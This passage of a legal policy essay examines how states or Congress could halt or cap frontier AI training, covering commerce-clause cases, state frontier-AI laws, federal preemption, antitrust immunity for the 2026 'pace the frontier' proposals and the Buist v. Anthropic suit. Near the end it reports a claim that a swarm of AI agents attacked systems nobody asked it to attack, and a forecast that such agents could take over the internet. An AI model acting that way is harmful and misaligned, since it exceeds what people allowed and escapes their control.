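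Giving a regulator confidential access for safety tests is easier to defend, particularly as a condition of a licence to train dangerous models. The government would compare the licence to the pesticide permits in *Monsanto*, and the developer would reply that training a model, like selling raisins, is an ordinary business. The government has the stronger argument if Congress has found the models hazardous. Its argument would be much weaker if the licence required developers to give up a share of their chips, because the Court in *Horne* rejected a demand for 47 per cent of a crop as a condition of selling the rest.

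## Limits on a single state restraining a national industry

If a single state halted AI training, developers could claim compensation and also argue that the halt was invalid under the dormant commerce clause because it burdened interstate trade too heavily. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Parker* in 1943, partly because the raisin program applied before packers shipped the raisins out of California. Courts now use different tests, and Congress can override even a state law that passes them.

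### The modern tests

Courts are strictest with laws that favour a state's own businesses or residents over those of other states, and almost always strike them down unless the state has no other way to achieve a legitimate purpose. In 1923, the Supreme Court struck down a West Virginia law that made gas companies serve local customers before sending gas to Ohio and Pennsylvania. A limit on total output is different because it reduces the supply to local buyers too.

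A law that treats everyone alike faces the more lenient test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which it stands unless its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Bruce Church grew cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them 31 miles away in California. An Arizona official ordered the company to pack them in Arizona, so that the boxes would show where the fruit came from. To obey, the company would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000, and the Court thought Arizona's interest in its growers' reputation was too slight to justify that.

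A more disputed rule concerned laws that control conduct in other states. New York set a minimum price for milk and banned the sale of Vermont milk that a dealer had bought for less. In *Baldwin v. Seelig* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it cancelled out Vermont farmers' price advantage. Connecticut made brewers promise not to charge more there than in neighbouring states. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Court struck down that law too, and said a state may not directly control commerce wholly outside its borders, whether or not it means to. Read literally, this rule could threaten many state laws, because companies often change a product everywhere to satisfy one large state.

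### How the justices divided in the pork case

Pork producers relied on that language in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California produces very little of the pork it eats, so its ban on selling meat from closely confined pigs fell almost entirely on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that the ban therefore controlled farming in other states.

All nine justices rejected an almost automatic rule against state laws that have this practical effect. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, read *Baldwin* and *Healy* as cases about discrimination, and the producers had conceded that California's ban did not discriminate.

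The justices disagreed much more about *Pike*:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Can judges weigh a law's economic costs against benefits such as animal welfare? | 6 | 3 |
| Had the producers described a large enough burden on interstate trade? | 5 | 4 |
| Should the producers' case continue? | 4 | 5 |

The producers lost even though a majority of justices agreed with them that the burden was large enough, and a majority also agreed that judges could compare it with a moral benefit. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed about the burden but thought judges could not make that comparison. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan thought judges could make such comparisons but that the burden was too small. That left only four justices who agreed with the producers on both questions.

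*Pike* therefore remains good law, though challenges under it are now harder to win. The Court also left open whether a state can directly regulate transactions elsewhere between people with no connection to that state. Gorsuch acknowledged that the Constitution places some territorial limits on state power, but he did not need to define them because California regulated only pork sold within the state.

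### State limits on natural gas

The Supreme Court has given states fairly wide latitude to regulate their own natural gas production. In *Cities Service Gas Co. v. Peerless Oil & Gas Co.* (1950), it upheld an Oklahoma order that set a minimum price at the well of seven cents per thousand cubic feet, more than buyers had been paying. The Court accepted that very cheap gas encouraged waste and that Oklahoma could protect one of its main natural resources. About 90 per cent of the field's gas went to other states, so out-of-state buyers paid most of the increase, but the same minimum applied to gas sold in Oklahoma.

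The ruling depended on Congress not having regulated the subject. In 1954 the Court decided that federal law already regulated the prices at which producers sold gas to interstate pipelines, and the next year it struck down a similar Oklahoma price order. The states kept control over production, which the federal Natural Gas Act expressly reserved to them.

In *Northwest Central Pipeline v. State Corporation Commission of Kansas* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a state production rule meant to influence what interstate pipelines bought. Kansas gave each well a share of a field's permitted output, and producers whose pipelines did not want the gas could save their unused share for later. The state began cancelling shares that went unused for too long, to push pipelines to take more Kansas gas before it drained toward other wells. An interstate pipeline company objected that this interfered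 with its choice of suppliers, but the Court found that the rule conflicted with neither the Natural Gas Act nor the Commerce Clause. The Kansas rule encouraged production, however, so the case only indirectly supports a state that wants to reduce it.

### The 1992 dispute over "OPEC-style" quotas

In 1992 several gas-producing states changed their quotas while prices were very low. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Big U.S. Gas Producing States Fan Prorationing Controversy* (1992), Oklahoma limited some wells to 25 per cent of their full flow for most of the year and 40 per cent in winter, though a well could always produce a fixed minimum. Oklahoma's law mainly affected about 1,000 very productive wells. Texas stopped relying on buyers' monthly nominations and began estimating demand from each field's production a year earlier. Louisiana was also considering changes, and the three states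 together produced 74 per cent of the country's marketed gas.

John Dingell of Michigan and Philip Sharp of Indiana, who led the House committees on energy, called statewide prorationing "an OPEC-style price support plan". They distinguished it from traditional regulation of a single reservoir, which protects neighbouring owners from drainage. A coalition of members of Congress from the Northeast and Midwest estimated that a 20 per cent price rise would cost consumers $3.8 billion a year, with New York paying an extra $173 million and Texas gaining $566 million.

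Mike Synar, a congressman from Oklahoma, replied that the state would still allow production of about 140 per cent of demand. He said the law would mostly change which producers sold the gas. But some small producers said they hoped for higher prices, and Oklahoma's gas price had already risen by 16 per cent since the law passed, which the coalition attributed to wells shutting down.

Dingell and Sharp asked federal agencies for help and got very little. Oil & Gas Journal reports that the agencies said a state could lawfully limit production on its own to conserve gas, but that states needed federal approval for a formal joint scheme. The Justice Department considered state quotas sovereign acts outside antitrust law. The FTC did note that a statewide limit, unlike one on a single reservoir, does not directly address drainage and may harm consumers. Opponents' main hope was to add a ban to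 an energy bill then before Congress.

### How three facts of Parker apply to AI

Almost all American raisins came from one part of California, and the U.S. Supreme Court called the surplus a problem "local in character". AI is only partly similar. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, but companies have built some of the largest data centres for training in places such as Abilene, Texas, and Memphis, Tennessee. Unlike a raisin grower, who could not move the vineyard, a developer can run a training job in another state without moving its engineers. The danger from a powerful model also extends beyond the state where it is trained.

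*Parker* also relied on the fact that the restraint applied before interstate shipment. The same would be true of a training halt if the computers were in California, because a developer trains a model before selling access to it. But this argument is much weaker than it was in 1943. In *Commonwealth Edison v. Montana* (1981), which concerned a tax on coal that mostly went to other states, the Supreme Court said that a state tax is not exempt from Commerce Clause review just because it is imposed before the goods enter interstate trade. The Court upheld the tax, since Montana charged the same rate wherever the coal went.

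Federal support is the fact from the raisin case least likely to hold for a state halt to AI training. Congress had paid for programs much like California's 1940 program, but the present administration has spent a year trying to discourage state AI laws. That opposition alone would not make a halt unlawful. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Court upheld a California tax rule that federal officials had long criticised, because statements of executive policy without the force of law could not invalidate it.

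California would therefore have to defend a halt mainly under *Ross* and *Pike*, with rather little help from *Parker*.

### What California could prohibit

A ban on large training runs inside California would be the easiest to defend, because it would treat local and outside companies alike and regulate only machines in the state. If California exempted its own start-ups, or allowed training runs on condition that the resulting models served Californians first, the ban would start to look discriminatory.

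The state's main difficulty would be showing that a halt had a local benefit. Developers could move their training to Texas, so a challenger could argue that the state had burdened a national industry for nothing. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's limit on truck length after evidence that longer trucks were about as safe as shorter ones. Courts usually defer to states on safety, but *Kassel* suggests that a state should be able to show a real improvement in it.

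California could try to prevent the move by forbidding companies based there to train large models anywhere. It has a better claim to regulate these companies than those based elsewhere, and in 1941 the Court let Florida punish one of its own citizens for how he collected sponges outside its territorial waters. The rule would also put local companies at a disadvantage, whereas New York's restriction on Vermont milk favored its own producers. But Florida was not regulating conduct inside another state. If Texas permitted large training runs, a California order to stop one in Abilene would test the territorial limits that *Ross* left undefined. A company could also move its headquarters out of California, which might end the state's claim over it.

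California could instead follow the approach of its pork law and ban the sale within the state of access to any model trained with more than a stated number of FLOP, wherever the training took place. After *Ross*, the ban's effect on developers elsewhere would not be enough to invalidate it. A developer could still train the model in Texas and sell access in the other 49 states, much as a farmer could sell non-compliant pork outside California. The ban would therefore make large training runs less profitable without stopping them. It would also protect Californians only partially, because a model can cause harm in a state where nobody is allowed to buy access to it.

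A sales ban seems to be a state's legally safest way to restrain training in other states, though it probably wouldn't be very effective. An order against that training would target the dangerous activity more directly, but it has much weaker legal support.

### What state frontier AI laws now require

No state has halted or capped AI training. California, New York and Illinois have frontier-model laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

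All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the laws in detail:

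| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, each state requires a report within 24 hours.

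A developer that meets these duties may train a model of any size. However, California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework. If the framework promised to stop training when a model showed a certain dangerous ability, continuing would apparently break state law. The developer could still change or remove that promise, provided it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

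California's legislature had tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to have the ability to shut down one of the largest models completely before they started training it. It would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even this bill did not cap training compute, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The existing laws affect companies nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as elsewhere. A developer can publish one safety framework for the whole country at little extra cost. But if three states set different compute ceilings, developers might have to follow the lowest one, and the burden on interstate trade would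 be much greater.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, Republican lawmakers were again trying to block states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

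Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1 the FTC proposed a policy statement that federal law implicitly overrides conflicting state AI laws, and gave Colorado's AI Act as an example. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

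The executive branch can override a state law only with power Congress has given it. An executive order addressed to federal officials does not repeal SB 53, and a policy statement is not a binding regulation. The FTC's theory would also require an actual conflict with a federal rule, and a state ceiling on training compute would not obviously conflict with a rule against deceiving consumers.

The lawsuits have settled very little so far. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court ruled. The FTC's proposal two months later used the law Colorado had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

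The Justice Department also supported xAI in its challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the ban while the case continued. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. Its claim is based on freedom of speech, so the case may never address how far a state can restrict a national industry.

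By late November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a ruling that federal law overrides a state AI law. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reports that the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 with nearly unanimous support despite the federal pressure.

### How Congress could end a state halt

Congress could end a California training halt with a single sentence in a statute, because valid federal law prevails over state law. It would not have to replace the halt with a federal safety rule. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it also barred states from regulating their prices, routes and services.

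In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. A federal law giving developers a right to train models free of state limits would avoid this problem, while one that only told states not to pass AI laws would be easier to attack.

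Bills proposed in 2026 would have very different effects on a halt. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would clearly have included a state law halting AI training.

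Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. A compute ceiling does not fit easily into any of these categories, so California could argue that the bill would override much of SB 53 but not a training halt. Developers would answer that Congress could hardly have meant to stop states from requiring reports while letting them ban training altogether.

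In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the bill became law, it might replace a state's halt on AI training with a federal power that officials could choose not to use.

Congress can also authorize a state law that the dormant commerce clause would otherwise forbid. In 1946 the Supreme Court upheld a South Carolina tax that applied only to insurers from other states, because Congress had approved state taxation of insurance. On November 19, 2026, Trahan proposed that the FRONTIER Act set only a minimum, leaving more protective state laws in force. That would keep the Act from overriding those laws, but it would not approve the burden they place on interstate trade. Courts expect Congress to give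 such approval very clearly, so a state that wanted to halt training would need Congress to write it into the Act.

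## Rival firms jointly asking the government for a limit

Congress might be more willing to limit AI training if the developers themselves asked for it. Under Noerr-Pennington immunity, named after two Supreme Court cases, rival firms do not break antitrust law by jointly asking the government to act, even if the action would reduce competition. Such a request can still look like the start of a cartel, because the firms have agreed on a restraint and want the government to enforce it.

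Pioneer and Parsley, the two Texas oil producers, used this freedom in 2020 when they asked the Railroad Commission to limit the state's output. They would have had no such protection if they had agreed to shut their own wells until the commission imposed the limit.

### The railroads and the coal companies

In the early 1950s, eastern railroads were losing long-distance freight to trucks. They hired a publicity firm to turn the public and Pennsylvania's officials against truckers, with material that seemed to come from independent civic groups. The governor vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks on the state's roads. The truckers sued, and in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them.

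Justice Hugo Black reasoned from *Parker* that if a government-imposed restraint is lawful, people should be free to ask for it. He added that legislators need to hear from those with a stake in their decisions, and that most people who lobby want something that benefits them. The railroads' lobbying therefore did not violate the Sherman Act, even though they wanted to hurt the truckers. The Court considered their deceptive publicity unethical but also outside the Act.

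*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same rule to executive officials. A small coal company claimed that the miners' union and the large producers had conspired to drive small ones out of business. Together, the union and the large producers had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for firms selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer. They had also urged the Authority to buy less coal on the spot market, where much of the supply was exempt from that wage. The Court held that this lobbying was legal even if it was part of a wider illegal scheme, and that the small company could not recover damages for what the Secretary did.

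However, a footnote in *Pennington* lets a judge admit evidence of lobbying if it helps to show the purpose of other conduct that is not immune. A jury may therefore get to read a company's letter to Congress, even though the letter itself can't be the offence.

### Requests that are a sham

Black left an exception in *Noerr* for a campaign that is a "mere sham", meaning a cover for interfering directly with a competitor's business. The Court first applied it in *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972). Established trucking companies had allegedly agreed to oppose every application by rivals for operating rights in California, whatever its merits, first before agencies and then in the courts. The Court confirmed that the protection also covers petitions to agencies and courts, but it let the case go ahead. If the allegations were true, the companies did not much care whether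 they won a given objection, because the expense and delay would keep rivals out anyway.

In *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), one company controlled more than 95 per cent of the billboard market in Columbia, South Carolina, and its owners were friendly with city officials. After a competitor arrived, the city restricted new billboards, which mostly hurt the newcomer. The Court held that the sham exception did not apply because the established company wanted the ordinance itself, whereas a sham means using the government's process, rather than its result, as a weapon. The Court also refused to make an exception for officials who conspire with the firms that lobby them.

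Two years later the Court set out a two-part test for lawsuits in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). A resort rented videodiscs to guests for viewing in their rooms. Eight film studios sued it for copyright infringement and lost, and the resort claimed that their suit had been a sham. Under the test:

1. The lawsuit must be objectively baseless, so that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to succeed.
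2. Only if it is baseless does the court look at motive, and ask whether the litigant was trying to harm a competitor through the process itself.

The studios easily passed the test because the copyright question was unsettled when they sued. A lawsuit brought for selfish reasons is still protected from antitrust liability if it was arguable, even if it loses.

The first part of the test is hard to apply to lobbying for a statute because a bill, unlike a lawsuit, has no legal merits. *Omni* is the better guide for a joint request to halt AI training. Developers who sincerely wanted the halt would be immune even if they expected it to protect their market share. A developer that objected to every small rival's training licence just to delay the decision would be more likely to lose that immunity.

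### Private standards

Companies sometimes lobby a private body whose rules governments tend to copy. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many states and cities adopt with little change. In 1980 its members were due to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that holds electrical wires, in certain buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 to 390.

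In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of plastic conduit sued a steel conduit producer, which argued that it had only been trying to influence the law. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the association that wrote the electrical code was a private body whose members included competitors with a financial interest in the result. The damages were for sales the plaintiff lost because the market followed the code, not because governments made it law.

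If frontier developers voted on a compute ceiling in their own standards body, they could not rely on Noerr-Pennington immunity just because they hoped Congress would adopt it. Proposing the ceiling directly to Congress would be much safer.

### The lawyers who stopped taking cases

*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) is the most important case for rival firms considering halting AI training together first and seeking a law that requires the halt afterwards.

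The city government of Washington, D.C., paid private lawyers to defend people who could not afford their own. The rates, $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it, had not changed since 1970. About 100 lawyers did most of this work. Their association lobbied for a raise, but even officials who sympathised did nothing. In August 1983 the lawyers decided to take no new cases after September 6 unless the city raised their pay.

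On that day about 90 per cent of the regular lawyers stopped. Within ten days officials were warning the mayor that the criminal courts were close to collapse. On September 19 the lawyers accepted an offer of $35 an hour. The city council passed it unanimously the next day, and the lawyers went back to work on September 21.

The FTC then charged the lawyers with an illegal boycott. The lawyers said that they had been petitioning. That was true in an ordinary sense of the word, since they had sought to influence a legislature, explained their cause to the press and obtained a statute. Justice John Paul Stevens was willing to assume that the old rates were too low and that better pay had produced better legal defence.

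The Supreme Court still found no immunity. Stevens explained that in *Noerr* any restraint on trade would have come from government action, whereas the Washington lawyers imposed the restraint themselves to get the government to act. For two weeks the city could not hire them at the old price, and this would have been true even if the council had never passed anything.

The lawyers also relied on a 1982 ruling that protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. The Court distinguished that case because the Mississippi boycotters wanted equal treatment and stood to gain no business advantage over competitors, whereas the lawyers wanted more money for themselves. Six justices applied the per se rule. The other three thought a boycott with a political message deserved closer scrutiny, but they agreed that *Noerr* did not cover it. The case was about an FTC order against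 future boycotts, so the lawyers did not have to pay damages.

Suppose four AI developers ask Congress to ban training runs above a certain size, and carry on training while Congress considers the ban. *Noerr* protects them. Now suppose they tell Congress that they have all agreed to stop such runs until it passes the ban. The request is still protected, but the stoppage is an agreement to restrict output, and customers could sue over it. If Congress then passed the ban, that would not excuse the stoppage in the weeks before the ban took effect.

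The developers would say that they, like the Mississippi boycotters, were acting for the public. I doubt this would be enough. The developers compete with one another, so even if a joint stoppage served the public, it would also give each of them a business advantage by relieving the fear of being overtaken.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the U.S. government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter was a direct request to a government, so *Noerr* clearly protects it from antitrust liability.

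Some officials and advisers were already hostile to AI companies that asked for rules. In August David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a testing agency would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks expected the agency to keep models waiting for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China.

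Dario Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase in his September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. His plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

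Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. For the second, Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, so he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. He was proposing pacing rather than a halt, and wrote that pacing meant giving companies time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the same day: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He said the subject had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks, and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Two days later he said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. He also wrote that pacing is not stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

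On September 15 FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the first public sign of the administration's view while speaking at Georgetown University. He offered his remarks as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he said companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time wanted barriers against new competitors, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious about this".

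The administration has also called the companies' request "moat-digging", a moat being business slang for whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable firm. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and federal regulators for a *broad* exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go well beyond a waiver for certain safety conversations, and the two sides may disagree partly because they have different requests in mind.

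The government has not rejected everything in the plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined principles for legislation in November, noted that a White House accord had since called for industry-wide steps similar to the plan's embedded evaluators. The evaluators need an antitrust waiver less than any other part of the plan, because each company can admit them separately.

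### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, in a case called *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and they want to represent a larger class.

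The plaintiffs allege that the four companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by making a horizontal agreement, meaning one between direct competitors, to slow improvements to their products. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes the alleged harm as paid subscribers getting less for their money. The plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

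The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. The confirmation came on September 15, when OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

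The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They probably don't need to, since the Supreme Court rejected a public-safety defence in *Professional Engineers*.

There was no reported ruling by early December 2026, so the claims were still only allegations.

### What counts as petitioning in the lawsuit

Some of the conduct in the case is lobbying, and the companies should be immune for it. This is how the main pieces seem likely to divide:

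| Conduct | Protected as petitioning? |
|---|---|
| Amodei's request for a waiver, and his call for governments to bind other developers | Yes |
| Approaches to Congress and regulators about an exemption | Yes |
| Several weeks of work between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Yes, if they were preparing a joint request; no, if they settled how fast to train or release models |
| OpenAI's decision to slow down without waiting for a law | No, but lawful if OpenAI made it alone |
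| An agreement to improve models more slowly | No |

Amodei's essay is hard to classify under *Noerr* because it addresses several audiences. Readers in Congress would see a policy proposal, but someone at OpenAI could also see an offer to a competitor. *Noerr* protects publicity aimed at changing the law, but such an offer does not become petitioning just because it appears in the same document.

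The plaintiffs also argue that the waiver request shows the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and that going ahead without permission shows intent. *Pennington* may let a judge admit the request for this purpose. The request alone proves little, since careful companies ask about the law before they act, and juries should not punish them for asking. Going ahead without permission would be more damaging, as it was for the gasoline buyers in *Socony-Vacuum*. But that comparison works only if the AI companies went ahead with an agreement, which the plaintiffs have to prove.

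### Was there an agreement, and did it hurt anyone?

Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs in a section 1 case must allege facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand the defendants' internal documents. Similar behaviour alone is not enough, because competitors often respond to the same events in the same way.

The *Buist* plaintiffs have more than similar behaviour. The chief executives publicly endorsed a proposal to coordinate, and one company confirmed private talks.

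It is much less clear what the companies are supposed to have agreed on. Altman wrote that the industry needs to pace the frontier, but he named no rate, date, model or training run. The one specific promise was to admit evaluators, which Anthropic made unilaterally and OpenAI chose to match. Amodei also described industry-wide coordination as a future step that would need the government's help, and endorsing a future agreement does not amount to making one. The evidence against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because Lehane mentioned work with only Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

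Amodei wrote one sentence that could help the plaintiffs. He said coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He seems to have meant that no company would fall behind for being careful. But an antitrust lawyer would point out that customers benefit when companies fear falling behind.

Injury may be the harder problem, because even under the per se rule a private plaintiff seeking damages has to prove a loss. Suppose the pact delayed a better model by three months, and that the better model was worth $5 a month more to a subscriber who pays the same fee either way. The subscriber has lost $15, or $45 after tripling. With a million such subscribers, the companies would owe $45 million. But to prove those damages, the plaintiffs have to show when the model would have arrived without the pact and how much better it would have been,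 and nobody can observe either. They also sued within a week of the essay, which left hardly any time for a delay to occur.

An injunction requires only a threat of injury, so that part of the claim is easier to support. The injunction would still be awkward to write, because a judge can forbid the companies to coordinate but can't sensibly order each of them to improve its models faster.

Most of these weaknesses in proving an agreement would disappear if internal records showed that the companies had compared training schedules and agreed to lengthen them. The public statements alone seem to be a better reason for the companies' lawyers to be cautious than a basis for claiming damages.

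### The argument over an exemption

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* published answers from a politically diverse panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal congressional exemption for AI companies, but many wanted guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that if regulators began to weigh safety against competition, companies would soon ask them to weigh every other social goal.

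Supporters of guidance complain that uncertainty discourages even harmless cooperation. Felstead wants the agencies to say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it per se. By June the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into collaboration among competitors, and several respondents asked for protection for joint safety work. Felstead also favours a narrow exception for a pause, but he opposes any general exemption from antitrust law and wants conditions that stop companies from using safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

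Evan Miller of the law firm V&E thinks the companies already have more room to coordinate than the debate over a waiver suggests. His *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes that offer different amounts of protection and oversight. One of the Chamber's experts suggested a standards organisation, though *Allied Tube* is a reason to be careful about who gets a vote in it.

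Critics of an exemption worry more about power. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown.

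Anthropic's defence is that its proposals burden the largest developers and spare their smaller rivals. A post on X in The Code/X Archive makes this case for the company, citing California's SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, both of which exempted companies below a certain size. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups with paperwork, but a weaker one to Ferguson, because a slowdown at the frontier would also hold back a large rival about to overtake the leader.

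The critics' suspicion is a good reason for Congress to be careful about what it grants, but it doesn't justify a court punishing the companies for asking, since *Noerr* and *Omni* protect companies that lobby for selfish reasons.

Guidance seems adequate for shared safety tests, incident reports and similar work, where the companies mainly need reassurance. It would not be adequate if the companies agreed to halt training, because private parties and states could still sue them unless Congress exempted the agreement. But if Congress were willing to do that, it could simply impose a halt itself.

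## Designing a government cap on training compute from the oil model

If Congress decided to limit AI training by law, it could borrow much of its design from Texas. Each part of the oil system needs a counterpart:

| Part | Texas oil | Cap on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Waste | Danger to the public |
| Unit | Barrels | FLOP |
| Total | Forecast demand | A number that Congress or an agency chooses |
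| Division | The same percentage for every non-exempt well | The same percentage, an equal ceiling or an auction |
| Exemptions | Marginal wells and new fields | Small training runs and some safety research |
| Proof of compliance | Meters, reports and certificates | Computer logs, auditors and chip tracking |
| Lifting the limit | The percentage rises with demand | A safety test that the law has to specify |

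The oil model's arithmetic and much of its enforcement carry over fairly well to a cap on training compute. Setting the total and the rule for lifting the limit is much harder, because Texas derived both from the oil market and AI safety has no equivalent.

### The finding and the unit

Texas could point to wells that had already flooded, while the evidence for a training halt consists mostly of test results, smaller incidents and forecasts. In his September essay, Amodei predicted that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Congress may act on a forecast, but this one comes from the head of a company with a stake in the outcome, so hearings and independent tests would make a better record.

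*Panama Refining* is a good reason for the statute to name the dangers it addresses. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei proposed mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Congress could start with a list like this.

Ideally the law would ban dangerous training directly, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), people do not yet understand the dangers well enough, so regulators have to use large training runs as a proxy. Lorica, who is sceptical of new AI rules, points out a similar problem in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) with banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It is unclear whether such a ban would cover a coding agent that improves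 a company's training software, a question that a limit in FLOP avoids.

FLOP measure the computation that goes into a model, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. Texas counted barrels because it wanted fewer barrels on the market, whereas a compute cap would limit arithmetic operations only as a proxy for danger.

### Compute thresholds in law and in proposals

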